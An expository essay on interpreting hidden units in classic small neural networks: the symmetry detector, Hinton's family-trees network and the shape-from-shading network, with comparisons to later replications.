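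Rumelhart and colleagues also built a network that had to use intermediate values, because its two inputs, with four possible patterns, could affect the output only through a single hidden unit. The unit's activity was 0 when only the first input was on, 0.2 when both were on, 0.6 when neither was on and 1 when only the second was on. The two inputs had large weights of opposite sign and slightly different size, which gave the two middle cases different values. The rebuilt version in the catalogue gave 0.007, 0.167, 0.553 and 0.971. "Second input without the first" describes when this unit is fully on, but it leaves out the difference between 0.2 and 0.6, which the later layers depended on.

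### Several detectors for T and C

A more visual task was to tell a T from a C at any position and in any of four orientations. Each letter consists of five squares. The T is a bar of three with a two-square stem, and the C is a bar of three with one more square attached to each end, both on the same side. Both letters have four pairs of squares at distance 1, two at √2, two at 2 and two at √5, so comparing pairs does not distinguish them, and a detector has to take in at least three squares at once.

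Rumelhart and colleagues arranged the hidden units in a grid, each connected to its own 3 × 3 patch of the image, and forced them all to have the same weights, so each network has only one receptive field to interpret. Different training runs produced four kinds of receptive field.

One detector has a weight of about +2 in the centre and −1 in each surrounding square. When the centre lies on the free end of a T's stem, only one other square of the letter falls in the patch, so the total is 2 − 1 = 1. Every square of a C has at least two others around it, so the total is never above zero. With a suitable bias, one hidden unit comes on for a T and none for a C. The unit is well described as detecting the end of a stem, which also explains the network's answer.

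Two other solutions used bar detectors, one vertical and one diagonal. The vertical detector's total reached at least 2 somewhere on every T and never exceeded 1 on a C. With the diagonal detector, a T turned on five hidden units and a C turned on three.

The fourth kind was the most common, and it is the least informative when read alone. All nine weights are negative and the bias is positive, so each unit stays on unless part of a letter falls inside its patch. The label "this patch is empty" predicts a unit's activity perfectly but doesn't explain how the network tells a T from a C. The difference appears only in the total number of patches each letter touches, which is 21 for a T and 20 for the more compact C, so the output unit has to detect a difference of one. Rumelhart and colleagues called the receptive field a compactness detector, but only the whole grid of units measures compactness.

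They also explained why inhibition was so common in all their simulations. Early in training, random hidden activity is as likely to worsen the output as to improve it, so the error is lowest if the output stays near 0.5. The quickest way to keep it there is to turn the hidden units off, which training can do by making the weights from the inputs negative, and many of those weights stay negative. This would also explain the XOR unit that detects "neither" and the parity units that count how many inputs are off. A reader who looks only for what turns a unit on could easily miss such features.

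According to the catalogue, its T-C networks also produced several kinds of detector, which fall into three families across 40 trained sets of weights.

### Binary addition

The last of these networks adds two two-bit binary numbers. The smallest solution that Rumelhart and colleagues describe has one hidden unit for each carry, so the units' roles can be named before training starts. The first unit comes on when both low-order bits are on. The second comes on when both high-order bits are on, or when one of them and the first carry are on.

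For 3 + 3, or 11 + 11 in binary, all four inputs are on. The low-order output receives 1 + 1 from the low-order bits and −2 from the first carry, so it stays off. The middle output receives a total of 3 from the high-order bits and the first carry, and −2 from the second carry, so it comes on. The highest output copies the second carry, so it also comes on. The result is 110, or 6.

Training with two hidden units failed about half the time because only one of them could send a signal to the other. If the receiving unit learned the first carry, it could not pass the carry to the other unit, and the network answered 100 for 3 + 3. Labeling that unit "first carry" was still accurate, although its position kept the carry from reaching everywhere it was needed. With a third hidden unit, the network always learned the task.

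In one of these larger networks, Rumelhart and colleagues named one hidden unit "no low-order bit is on" and another "the sum is less than two", but said that the conditions for the third were "more complex". They warned that hidden units are usually hard to interpret, especially when a network has more of them than it needs, because the pattern over all the units is what matters.

Their table of activities, however, shows that the third unit is on for all ten pairs of numbers that add up to 3 or less, and off for all six that add up to 4 or more. The unit can therefore be labeled "the sum is less than four", which is the exact opposite of the highest output bit. The connections among the hidden units make this hard to see in the weights, but sorting the 16 activities by sum shows it immediately.

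The three units still don't explain the whole network, because sums of 4, 5 and 6 can all leave every hidden unit off but require different outputs. The direct connections from the inputs must therefore distinguish these sums. This unit is poor evidence for the general warning, though the warning may well be right for larger networks.

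## The two-unit symmetry detector

In their 1986 *Nature* article, Rumelhart and colleagues described a network small enough for a reader to account for every weight, yet its hidden units are still hard to name. It has six inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output should be on when the input string reads the same in both directions, as 101101 does. Eight of the 64 possible strings are symmetric, because the first three inputs can take any values and the last three must mirror them.

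No single input gives evidence about whether a string is symmetric, because each input is on in half of the symmetric strings (4 of 8) and half of the asymmetric ones (28 of 56). As with XOR, a single unit that adds up weighted inputs therefore cannot solve the task.

### Training and the learned weights

The network has two hidden units and one output unit. Training started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 strings. After each sweep, the procedure changed every weight using the gradient for the whole set, with a learning rate of 0.1. It also added 0.9 times the previous change, a method now called momentum, which speeds up learning when successive gradients point the same way.

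Training used every possible string, which left none for testing the network, so the evidence that it had learned a general rule has to come from the weights.

| Hidden unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Each hidden unit has a weight of −8.8 to the output unit, which has a bias of 6.4. The output is therefore on unless a hidden unit turns it off. (The longer account in Rumelhart and colleagues' book chapter says that an active hidden unit turns the output on, but this is a slip.)

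The hidden biases are negative. If they are equal, they must lie between about −0.6 and −2.4 for the network to answer correctly with these weights. The calculations below use −1.1 for both.

### Why symmetric strings cancel

In each hidden unit, the weights for two mirrored inputs are equal in size and opposite in sign. Grouping the inputs into these pairs gives the total that unit A receives from them, before its bias:

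14.2(x₁ − x₆) − 3.6(x₂ − x₅) + 7.2(x₃ − x₄)

Here x₁ to x₆ are the six inputs. In a symmetric string, each bracket is zero, so the total is zero whichever inputs are on. The total measures the imbalance between the two halves of the string, and its sign gives the direction.

Equal and opposite weights are not enough, however, because the differences in an asymmetric string might also cancel. The sizes of the weights prevent this. They are close to the ratio 1:2:4, and with them the first half of the string can contribute eight different sums to unit A:

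| First half | 010 | 000 | 011 | 001 | 110 | 100 | 111 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 14.2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |

The second half, read from the outside in, contributes one of the same sums with its sign reversed. The two contributions cancel only if the halves match. The sums are almost evenly spaced, like consecutive whole numbers, because 1, 2 and 4 are the place values of a three-digit binary number. The smallest imbalance an asymmetric string can produce in unit A is 3.4.

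With weights in the ratio 1:2:3, the network would misclassify some strings. If all three weights in the first half were positive, 110 and 001 would both give a sum of 3. The asymmetric string 110100 would then produce an imbalance of zero, and the network would classify it as symmetric.

Other ratios also work, such as 2:3:6, which also gives eight different sums, but 1:2:4 allows the smallest weights. If every asymmetric string has to produce an imbalance of at least 1, the smallest weight must be at least 1, the next at least 2 and the largest at least 4. This may help explain why training finds the 1:2:4 ratio, since it starts from small weights and has to enlarge them.

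Rumelhart and colleagues tried strings of various lengths and were surprised to find that two hidden units were always enough. A person designing the network by hand might have checked each mirrored pair separately, which means solving an XOR problem for every pair. The researchers said they often discovered such small solutions by giving a network more hidden units than it needed and noticing that it left some unused. With only two hidden units, however, longer strings require a wider range of weights. If the weights kept doubling, the largest weight for a string of 20 inputs would have to be 512 times the smallest.

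### Why the network needs both units

A logistic unit becomes steadily more active as its net input rises, so it can respond to a large positive imbalance or a large negative one, but not to both. Unit A comes on when the imbalance is positive. Unit B has almost the same weights with the signs reversed, so it comes on when unit A's imbalance is negative, and every asymmetric string turns on exactly one of the two units.

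The table follows one symmetric string and three asymmetric ones through the network.

| String | Imbalance in A | Activity of A | Activity of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 101001 | 7.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 100101 | −7.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 110100 | 3.4 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

For 101101, both hidden units receive only their bias of −1.1, which gives each an activity of 0.25. Together they lower the output's net input from 6.4 to 2.0, so the output stays on. Turning off the fourth input changes the string to 101001 and creates an imbalance of 7.2 in unit A. That unit turns almost fully on, and the output's net input falls to −2.4. Reversing the string to 100101 has the same effect through unit B. The last row shows a string with the smallest imbalance, which the network still classifies correctly.

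Unit A's activity alone is enough to identify a symmetric string. It is 0.25 for all eight symmetric strings, at least 0.91 for half of the asymmetric strings and about 0.01 or less for the rest. But the output unit cannot separate the strings using unit A alone, because it cannot turn on for a middle value and off for both higher and lower ones. Unit B is therefore necessary, even though it adds almost no information about the string.

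Removing either hidden unit would leave the output on for the 28 asymmetric strings that unit had detected, so the network would get only 36 of the 64 strings right. A network that always answered "not symmetric" would get 56 right. Removal gives a sensible picture of the units' importance here because neither unit can compensate for the loss of the other.

### How often training finds this solution

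Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams themselves published more than one version. *Learning Internal Representations* shows a network that took 1,208 sweeps to train. Its weights have the same ratio, with sizes of about 3.2 for the outermost pair of inputs, 6.3 for the next and 12.5 for the innermost. In the *Nature* network, the order is reversed, with the largest weights on the outermost pair and the smallest on the middle pair.

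Both networks classify every string correctly, but their hidden units divide the asymmetric strings differently. In the *Nature* network, 100000 and 100100 both turn on unit A, because the positive weight from the first input is larger in magnitude than the negative weight from the fourth. In the other network, the fourth input has the larger weight, so the two strings turn on different hidden units. A reader who knows only that a network's weights have a 1:2:4 ratio therefore can't work out which strings a particular unit responds to.

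*6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, a page in cybertronai's 2026 catalogue of rebuilt experiments, reports training the network from 30 random starts.

| Result after 5,000 sweeps | Runs |
|---|---|
| All 64 strings correct, weights in a 1:2:4 ratio | 17 |
| All 64 strings correct, a different ratio | 3 |
| 90–94% of strings correct | 6 |
| 87.5% correct, always answering "not symmetric" | 4 |

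Of the 20 runs that learned the task, 17 found the 1:2:4 ratio. In one of them, the weight sizes were 1.89, 3.77 and 7.50, or 1:1.99:3.97. The other three had one ratio between 1.3 and 1.6, as in 2:3:6, where the second size is 1.5 times the first. The largest weights could fall on any of the three pairs, but the page doesn't give the number of runs with each arrangement. According to the page, its main example matches the original figure because the largest weights are on the innermost pair, but this is the arrangement in the network that took 1,208 sweeps.

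These results support the claim that successful solutions usually have the 1:2:4 pattern. They are weaker evidence about how often the original procedure succeeded, because the rerun represents an off input as −1 instead of 0, starts from a wider range of weights, and uses a higher learning rate and more momentum. According to the page, inputs of 0 and 1 also lead to the 1:2:4 pattern, but less reliably.

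The training settings make it almost meaningless to compare the rerun's median of 1,230 sweeps with the original 1,425, although the page presents the two as close. According to the page, the rerun averages the error over the 64 strings, while the original summed it. With the same learning rate, averaging makes each gradient step 64 times smaller.

Rumelhart and colleagues said that training very rarely got stuck in a poor solution, except in networks with just enough connections for the task. A symmetry network with two hidden units fits that description, which makes the ten failed runs less surprising. The rerun's page suggests that the original researchers may have restarted stalled runs or selected good ones, but their article doesn't give a success rate for this task, so the suggestion can't be checked.

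### A unit that is understood but hard to name

Unit A's weights fully explain when it is on (has an activity above one half) and why it is necessary, but the unit is harder to name. "Asymmetry detector" describes it imperfectly, because it is on only for asymmetric strings but off for half of them. The table shows how well this and other descriptions predict whether the unit is on.

| Description of when unit A is on | Strings predicted correctly, out of 64 |
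|---|---|
| The string is asymmetric | 36 |
| More inputs are on in the first half than in the second | 48 |
| Input 1 is on and input 6 is off | 52 |
| As above, or inputs 1 and 6 match, input 3 is on and input 4 is off | 60 |
| As above, or both of those pairs match, input 2 is off and input 5 is on | 64 |

The description "asymmetric" is right for 36 strings, the same number as predicting that the unit is always off. "More inputs are on in the first half" counts all three pairs equally, although their weights in the network differ. The best short description mentions only the outermost pair, which has the largest weights.

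The last description is exactly right. It compares the pairs in order of their weights and stops at the first pair that differs. A person can state it without listing the 28 strings, so it passes a strict test for a nameable feature. But it is a procedure copied from the weights. Nothing about symmetry makes the outermost pair more important than the middle one, or makes input 2 count in the opposite direction from inputs 1 and 3. There are six ways to assign the three weight sizes to the pairs and eight ways to choose their signs, and all 48 combinations solve the task equally well. A person looking only at the strings would have no reason to group them this way.

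A reader can therefore understand unit A without a familiar concept that matches its activity. Someone who knows the weights can calculate the unit's response to any string, predict the effect of removing it and explain why its partner's weights have the opposite signs. The familiar concept, asymmetry, describes the two units together, because a string is asymmetric exactly when one of them is on.

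Someone who recorded only unit A's activity would notice that it never came on for a symmetric string and might confidently label it an asymmetry detector. The label would seem to explain the unit's negative weight to the output, but it would fail for the 28 asymmetric strings that leave the unit off. The person would not know why until they tested those strings or looked at the weights.

### Symmetry in a Boltzmann machine

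In *Learning Symmetry Groups with Hidden Units*, Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton (1986) used the Boltzmann machine to study a broader version of the problem, with mirror, rotational and translational symmetry in square grids of on/off inputs. In the mirror task, the network had to identify whether each grid's axis of symmetry was vertical, horizontal or diagonal. A network without hidden units cannot learn these tasks, for the same reason it cannot learn the six-input version. The Boltzmann learning procedure found weights that made the hidden units useful.

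They described the trained hidden units as higher-order feature detectors, meaning that the units respond to combinations of inputs. This description does not specify which feature each unit detects.

The cancellation in the six-input network suggests how such a unit could work. If its weights were equal and opposite on the two sides of the vertical axis, every grid with vertical symmetry would give it a total input of zero, while most other grids would not. With a negative bias, its activity would be evidence against a vertical axis. This evidence would be uncertain, because a Boltzmann unit with a net input of −1.1 is still on a quarter of the time at the standard level of randomness. The network would have to combine evidence from several units. That would be a clear description of the unit's role, but the grids that turned it on could have as little in common as the 28 strings that turn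 on unit A.

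## Nationality, generation and branch units in the family-trees network

The same *Nature* article also describes a network that learned facts about two families. Some of its hidden units encode familiar properties, whereas the symmetry network's units are easy to explain but hard to name. One unit separates English people from Italians, one encodes a person's generation, and one encodes the branch of the family. None of these properties appears in the inputs or the outputs. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

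### Two families and five layers

Each family has 12 people in three generations. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, while Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria is James's wife, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife is Margaret, and Jennifer's husband is Charles. The Italian family has the same structure with different names, so each English person has an Italian counterpart, such as Alfonso for Colin.

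The network receives a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "mother", and must output the person who completes the fact, here Victoria. The 12 relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The two families provide 104 questions. Eight of these have two right answers, because Colin, Charlotte and their Italian counterparts each have two aunts and two uncles, and the network must turn on both outputs. Some later papers count each answer separately, which gives 112 facts.

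The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships. The person units feed one group of six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person. The network has 576 weights, not counting biases. Hinton trained it on 100 of the questions and kept four for testing. By the end of training, the output units for right answers all had activities above 0.8, and those for wrong answers were all below 0.2.

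### Inputs without any similarity

As in the encoder networks, each item has its own input unit, so the input patterns for any two people differ by the same amount. Colin's pattern is as different from his sister's as from an Italian grandmother's. The outputs use the same kind of code.

Hinton chose this coding to make the task difficult. Men and women tend to differ in size, so a network whose inputs described people's appearance might develop a feature for sex without learning anything about families. He removed all such clues from the inputs. If two people come to have similar patterns of activity in the hidden layer, it is probably because similar facts hold for them. He compared the inputs to words, because words with similar meanings seldom have similar forms.

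If we treat a hidden unit as either on or off, it divides the 24 people into two groups, and there are more than eight million ways to do that. Hinton described learning as a search for divisions that make the facts easy to express. He also noted that one can list the people who turn a unit on instead of saying the unit means "old", which avoids an argument about whether the network understands the word. Some of the learned divisions can still be named, because they match ones that people already use when they talk about families.

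### What the six person units encode

The published weights are unusually easy to read because only one person is on at a time. A hidden unit's net input is the weight from that person plus the bias, so its 24 weights show how it responds to every person, and readers don't have to work out how inputs combine. However, researchers can't test a unit's label, such as "nationality", on a new person, because a 25th person would need an extra input unit with its own weights.

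Unit 1 mainly distinguishes English people from Italians. Most of the other units respond in nearly the same way to an English person and their Italian counterpart, so Colin and Alfonso have similar codes apart from unit 1. What the network learns about one of them therefore tends to carry over to the other.

Unit 2 encodes generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle generation. For example, net inputs of 4, 0 and −4 for the three generations would give activities of 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. As with the 8-3-8 encoder, rounding the activities to on and off would lose the middle value. The order of the levels is also useful, because moving from the youngest generation to the middle changes the activity in the same direction as moving from the middle to the oldest.

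Unit 6 encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to, presumably Christopher and Penelope's or Andrew and Christine's. Hinton does not discuss how the unit responds to Colin and Charlotte, who are descended from both couples.

He did not name units 3, 4 and 5. None of them encodes sex, and most do not encode nationality. The facts show that the code must contain more than the three named features. Margaret and Victoria are both English and in the second generation. If unit 6 codes Margaret as being on her husband's side of the family, she and Victoria match on all three features, yet they have different husbands. Either an unnamed unit or small differences in the activity of the named units must then distinguish them.

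### Why sex appears among the relationship units

Hinton was at first surprised that no person unit encodes sex. He explained that each of the 12 relationship terms determines the sex of the answer, since a father is always male and an aunt always female, so the network doesn't need to encode the sex of the person in the question.

The network could use identical codes for Christopher and Penelope and still answer every question about them. They have the same son and daughter, and although Christopher has a wife and Penelope has a husband, the training set has no questions about Christopher's husband or Penelope's wife. The same is true of each brother and sister. Colin and Charlotte, for example, have the same parents, aunts and uncles, and only Colin has a sister and only Charlotte has a brother.

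Hinton pointed out that a feature for sex would have helped if the relationships had included a term such as "spouse". "Christopher, spouse" and "Penelope, spouse" have different answers, so their codes would have to differ.

Sex does appear in the six hidden units that receive the relationships, where one unit is devoted entirely to predicting the sex of the answer. The label "sex" is the best supported in the network because it describes both the unit's input and its use. The unit divides the 12 relationship terms into six male and six female ones, a distinction the later layers need.

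These results also show that a missing feature can reflect the training questions more than the network. The network had represented sex in the only place where it was useful, but someone who expected a sex unit among the units encoding people might conclude that it had failed to discover sex.

### From Colin to his aunts

The units of the central layer combine features of the person with features of the relationship. Hinton gives the example of a unit that comes on when the person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, as "husband" does in these families. The unit can then turn on a feature meaning "old" in the layer that describes the answer. He calls this a micro-inference, which means inferring some features of the answer from some features of the question.

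One such unit helps with several facts. If "old" means the first generation, this one applies to eight questions, because each family has two grandfathers with wives and two grandmothers with husbands. A network that used a separate unit for each question would need 104 of them, but the central layer has only 12. All the relationships follow one of three patterns:

| Generation of the answer | Relationships | Questions |
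|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | husband, wife, brother, sister | 32 |
| One older | father, mother, uncle, aunt | 32 |
| One younger | son, daughter, nephew, niece | 40 |

Hinton published the activities of all the units for the question about Colin's aunts, but he did not interpret the central units individually. The features he did name suggest how the network could reach the answer. The person units encode Colin as English and in the third generation. The relationship units encode "aunt" as requiring a female answer, and some must also encode that an aunt is one generation older. Central units could combine "third generation" with "one older" to get "second generation", while nationality passes through unchanged. The next layer would then represent an Englishwoman of the second generation.

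Three people fit that description: Margaret, Jennifer and Victoria. Margaret and Jennifer are Colin's aunts, but Victoria is his mother. The named units therefore explain most of the answer, but the network must also use some difference between "aunt" and "mother" that none of the named features provides. Branch doesn't separate the aunts from the mother, because Margaret married into one side of the family and Jennifer was born into the other.

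The names also apply only to the units that encode the person in the question. The layer of six units just before the outputs encodes people as answers in its own way, and Hinton did not name any of its units.

Hinton later used the network in a course lecture to argue that two theories of concepts are compatible. One theory defines a concept by its features, and the other by its relationships to other concepts. According to *Deep Neural Networks* (Bochman, 2017), a set of notes on the course, he said that a network can use features to implement a web of relationships, and can "intuit" an answer in a single forward pass without explicit reasoning. The Colin example illustrates the claim, although nobody had traced all the features it depends on.

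### Weight decay as an aid to reading

Hinton introduced weight decay into this experiment to make the weights easier to interpret. After each update, the program reduced the size of every weight by 0.2%. This has the same effect as adding a penalty for large weights to the error:

E + (λ/2) Σ w²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient for each weight is λw, so it shrinks all weights by the same percentage, and large weights shrink by larger amounts.

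A weight that does nothing to reduce the error halves about every 350 sweeps. After 1,500 sweeps, a useless starting weight of 0.3 would shrink to 0.015 and be almost invisible in a Hinton diagram. A weight of 5 loses 0.01 in each sweep, so it stays at 5 only if the error gradient raises it by the same amount. The final size of a weight therefore indicates its usefulness, in the sense of how quickly the error would rise if the weight became slightly smaller. This isn't necessarily the same as how much the error would rise if the weight were removed.

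The published training times for the network are probably wrong. Hinton reported that it needed 573 sweeps to reach a negligible error without weight decay, and that the published weights came from 1,500 sweeps with weight decay. Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, trained the network four times with Hinton's settings and needed about 15,000 sweeps on average. He reports that Hinton confirmed the published times were probably erroneous. This does little to weaken the interpretation of the weights, because longer training would only have shrunk the useless ones further.

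Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, so it can favour splitting one feature across two similar units. A single unit with a weight of 4 adds 16 to the sum, while two units with weights of 2 could have the same effect and add only 8. In general, splitting a weight w into two equal halves reduces its contribution from w² to w²/2. A reader might then mistake one feature for two weaker ones. Removing either unit would also leave half of the feature's effect in place, so each would look less important than the feature is.

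Sharing doesn't always reduce the weight penalty. If two units halve their outgoing weights but both need full-size incoming weights, the duplicate incoming weights add to the penalty. This may be why Hinton says sharing happens only sometimes.

### Seven right answers out of eight

The four withheld questions tested whether the network had learned more than a list of facts. Hinton ran the whole procedure twice, from different random weights. One network answered all four questions correctly and the other answered three. He counted an answer as correct if the right output was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. The activities were less clear-cut than those for the training questions. In *Nature*, Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the network that answered all four correctly.

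The network must have used structure that connects different facts, because direct correlations between inputs and outputs can't explain this success. During training, the person in each withheld question had appeared only with other answers, so the correlation counted against the right one.

In all four test questions, the network wrongly activated, to a slight degree, the right person's counterpart in the other family. We would expect this if the two families share most of their units and little except unit 1 distinguishes them.

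Seven right answers out of eight is a small sample, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. The published weights come from only one network, and Hinton does not say whether the other network had units for nationality, generation and branch. He also does not report removing a unit or show the outgoing weights of the person units. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that the network learned the structure of the families, but much weaker evidence that it depended on the three named units.

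Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, objected that Hinton's test questions were unsuitable and his experiment had no control condition to show that the network had drawn an analogy between the families. Their experiments addressed both problems and supported his conclusion.

An example from Melz shows why a control matters. A network might learn that a person's sister is a female of about the same age. It could then work out that Sophia is Alfonso's sister without using the matching fact about Charlotte and Colin. Success on that question would be good evidence that the network had learned features such as generation, but not that it had used an analogy.

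### What happens when more facts are missing

Melz trained the network on all the English facts and all but four of the Italian ones, using a faster variant of backpropagation. Without weight decay, the network learned every training fact but answered none of the four withheld questions, whereas it answered three of them when weight decay was added.

The hidden activities help explain the difference. Without weight decay, the person units loosely separated the English from the Italians but had no clear organisation within each family. In the layer before the outputs, the patterns of activity for the same person as an answer were scattered, depending on the question. Weight decay brought those patterns close together. Hinton had introduced weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret, but in Melz's networks it also changed the hidden representations.

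Melz then tried a more direct method, forcing each Italian to have the same weights as the matching English person on all but one of the person units. He fixed the weights to the remaining unit at +10 for every English person and −10 for every Italian, and imposed a similar arrangement on the output side. This built in by hand the code that Hinton's network had partly learned, in which one unit represents nationality and the rest are shared. The network answered all four withheld questions. When Melz added weight decay, it recovered nearly all the missing facts even with 26 of the 52 Italian facts withheld.

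This is the best evidence that a nationality unit is useful, because it shows that a network with such a unit, and shared codes elsewhere, can generalize well. It doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces one.

Without such help, the original network had trouble generalizing when training left out many facts, as Paccanaro and Hinton acknowledge in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*. Melz found the same pattern. When he withheld 13 or 26 Italian facts, training without weight decay recovered almost none of them. Training with weight decay recovered more, but a smaller share than when he withheld four.

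The remaining facts contained enough information to do better. *Analogical Transfer by Constraint Satisfaction* (Melz and Holyoak, 1991) used a program that matches the two families and copies missing facts from one to the other. The program recovered all the missing facts when half of one family's were removed, but only 23% of them when 20–30% were removed from both families.

Paccanaro and Hinton's method represents each person as a short list of numbers and each relationship as a matrix, a grid of numbers that converts one person's list into approximately the answer's. After training on 84 of the 112 facts, it generally completed all 112. In a solution trained on all the facts, with three numbers per person, one of the three was almost a nationality feature. A very different kind of model thus also came close to isolating nationality, which suggests that it is a natural feature for this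 task.

### Shared structure in 100 networks

A larger study, *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* by Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland, supports the claim that such networks learn the similarity between the families, but not the claim that single units represent it. They trained a simplified network from 100 random starts. The network had one hidden layer of 12 units and separate relationship inputs for each family, as if "uncle" and "zio" were unrelated words.

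They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of weights into patterns that can each involve many inputs and many hidden units. They tested whether each pattern's weights for counterparts in the two families were more alike than in 95% of random rearrangements. Every network had at least one pattern that passed, and the median number was four. About 54% of the networks would have had none by chance alone.

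The two families match in two ways. Flipping a tree from left to right and swapping the sexes leaves its structure unchanged, so Christopher can correspond to Roberto or to Francesca. In Hinton's network, the shared relationship inputs rule out the second match, because "wife" means the same thing in both families. With separate relationship inputs for each family, nothing favours either match. When Lampinen and colleagues counted both, every network had at least three patterns that reflected one match or the other.

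They also often found patterns for the sex of the answer, as in Hinton's relationship unit. But each pattern is a combination of weights and need not correspond to any single hidden unit. The result is good evidence that the networks regularly learn nameable features of the families, but it doesn't show where in the network those features are represented.

### A rebuild in 2026

In the 2026 catalogue of rebuilt experiments, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task* rebuilds this network with the original layer sizes and reports results from ten random starts. Six of the ten networks learned all the training questions. On average, the ten answered 1.9 of their four withheld questions correctly.

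According to the page, this is equivalent to a score of two out of four in the original paper, where Hinton reported four and three. The rebuild scored worse even though its test was easier. An answer counted as correct if the most active output was one of the right ones, whereas Hinton checked all 24 outputs. The average also includes the four networks that had not learned their training questions.

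The families in the rebuild are different too. Colin's parents are Arthur and Margaret instead of Victoria and James, and Margaret and Jennifer are sisters. These differences in parentage reduce the number of questions from 104 to 100. Both versions have 112 individual answers, but the page compares its 112 answers with Hinton's 104 questions and wrongly attributes the difference to how it counts uncles.

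The page describes in detail the person units of one of the three networks that answered three withheld questions correctly. It numbers the units from 0.

| Feature | Hinton's network | 2026 rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | unit 1 | units 0, 1 and 4 |
| Generation | unit 2 | units 2 and 3, in opposite directions |
| Branch | unit 6 | units 1, 4 and 5 |

Nationality, generation and branch appear here too, but each is spread over at least two units, and units 1 and 4 encode both nationality and branch. These descriptions come from looking at bar charts, not from measuring how well each feature predicts a unit's activity. The network's one mistake on the withheld questions, naming Maria instead of Francesca as Gina's mother, is consistent with these descriptions. Both are first-generation Italian women, so the answer was wrong only about the branch.

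The person codes in *family_trees* (2023), a teaching simulation, are "not totally systematic". Its documentation says that Hinton's small number of hidden units and very long training forced his network to develop more systematic ones. The rebuild suggests that these conditions are not enough, because it had the same six person units and trained for 10,000 sweeps.

The rebuild had no weight decay, and Melz's results make that a plausible reason for its weaker generalization. It also used a different activation function and error measure. cybertronai switched because networks with logistic hidden units got stuck, and asks how the original trained at all. Melz's four runs suggest that the original settings work but need about 15,000 sweeps. It is still unclear which of these changes, if any, spread the features out, because the table compares only one network from each experiment.

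## Receptive and projective fields in the shape-from-shading network

Hinton named the person units in the family-trees network from their incoming weights alone. The network that Lehky and Sejnowski described in 1988 shows what a reader can miss that way. It uses the shading in an image to estimate how a surface curves, but the incoming weights of most of its hidden units suggest a name unrelated to curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) gave a longer account in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, a chapter written for a neuroscience course.

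### Curvature from light and dark

How much a surface bends at a point depends on direction. A cylinder, for example, is straight along its length and bends most around its circumference. The largest and smallest curvatures at a point are the principal curvatures, and their directions are perpendicular. The network had to output both values, positive for a bump and negative for a hollow, and the direction of the larger.

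Shading depends on curvature and on where the light is. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light, and its brightness falls with the cosine of the angle as it turns away. Suppose a vertical cylinder stands in front of a viewer and the light comes from behind the viewer's head. The brightness is 1 at the middle of the cylinder, 0.87 where the surface has turned 30° away, and 0.5 where it has turned 60° away. The image is a bright vertical band that fades smoothly on both sides. Moving the light to the left shifts the band to the left, and raising the light dims the band, but it stays vertical. The band's direction is therefore evidence about the direction of curvature wherever the light is.

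The sign of the curvature is harder to recover, because a bump under light from above can look the same as a hollow under light from below. Sejnowski and Lehky avoided this ambiguity by assuming the light always came from above. They also gave both principal curvatures the same sign, which ruled out saddle shapes.

### The network and its training

The network has 122 input units in two overlaid hexagonal arrays of 61. At each point of the image, an ON unit responds to a spot that is lighter than its surroundings and an OFF unit to a spot that is darker. Sejnowski and Lehky fixed these receptive fields in advance, copying a pattern found in the retina. The inputs do not respond to uniform light, and they partly compensate for changes in the light's direction.

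The 24 output units form a grid of four rows and six columns, and each column has its own preferred direction of curvature. The top two rows represent the smaller principal curvature and the bottom two the larger. Within each pair, the upper row is for convex surfaces and the lower row for concave ones. A single unit's activity is ambiguous because many combinations of direction and amount of curvature can produce it. The direction has to be read from the relative activities along a row, much as people distinguish colours from the relative activities of three broadly tuned receptors. This works less well for the amount of curvature because the rows' peaks, at +8 and −8, are too far apart for their responses to overlap. The researchers acknowledged that the network represents curvature poorly.

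The network has 27 hidden units between its inputs and outputs, and 3,942 weights. The training set had 2,000 images of parabolic surfaces that differed in curvature, direction, position and lighting. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also gave good estimates for new images. A correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so the hidden units are part of a good but imperfect solution.

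### Hidden units that look like bar detectors

Sejnowski and Lehky drew each hidden unit as a Hinton diagram, with two hexagons for the incoming weights and a rectangle for the outgoing ones. In most units, the incoming weights formed elongated positive and negative regions side by side. A bar of light strongly excites such a unit if the bar covers a positive region and matches its orientation.

Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1962 that neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond better to bars and edges than to spots. Many researchers assumed that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Someone who tested the network's hidden units with bars of light would probably have concluded the same about them.

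But Sejnowski and Lehky left sharp boundaries out of the training images so that shading would be the only cue. An elongated receptive field is still useful for an image like the cylinder, because a positive strip with negative flanks responds to a soft-edged band as well as to a sharp one. The unit called a "bar detector" does respond to bars, but the network was never trained to find them.

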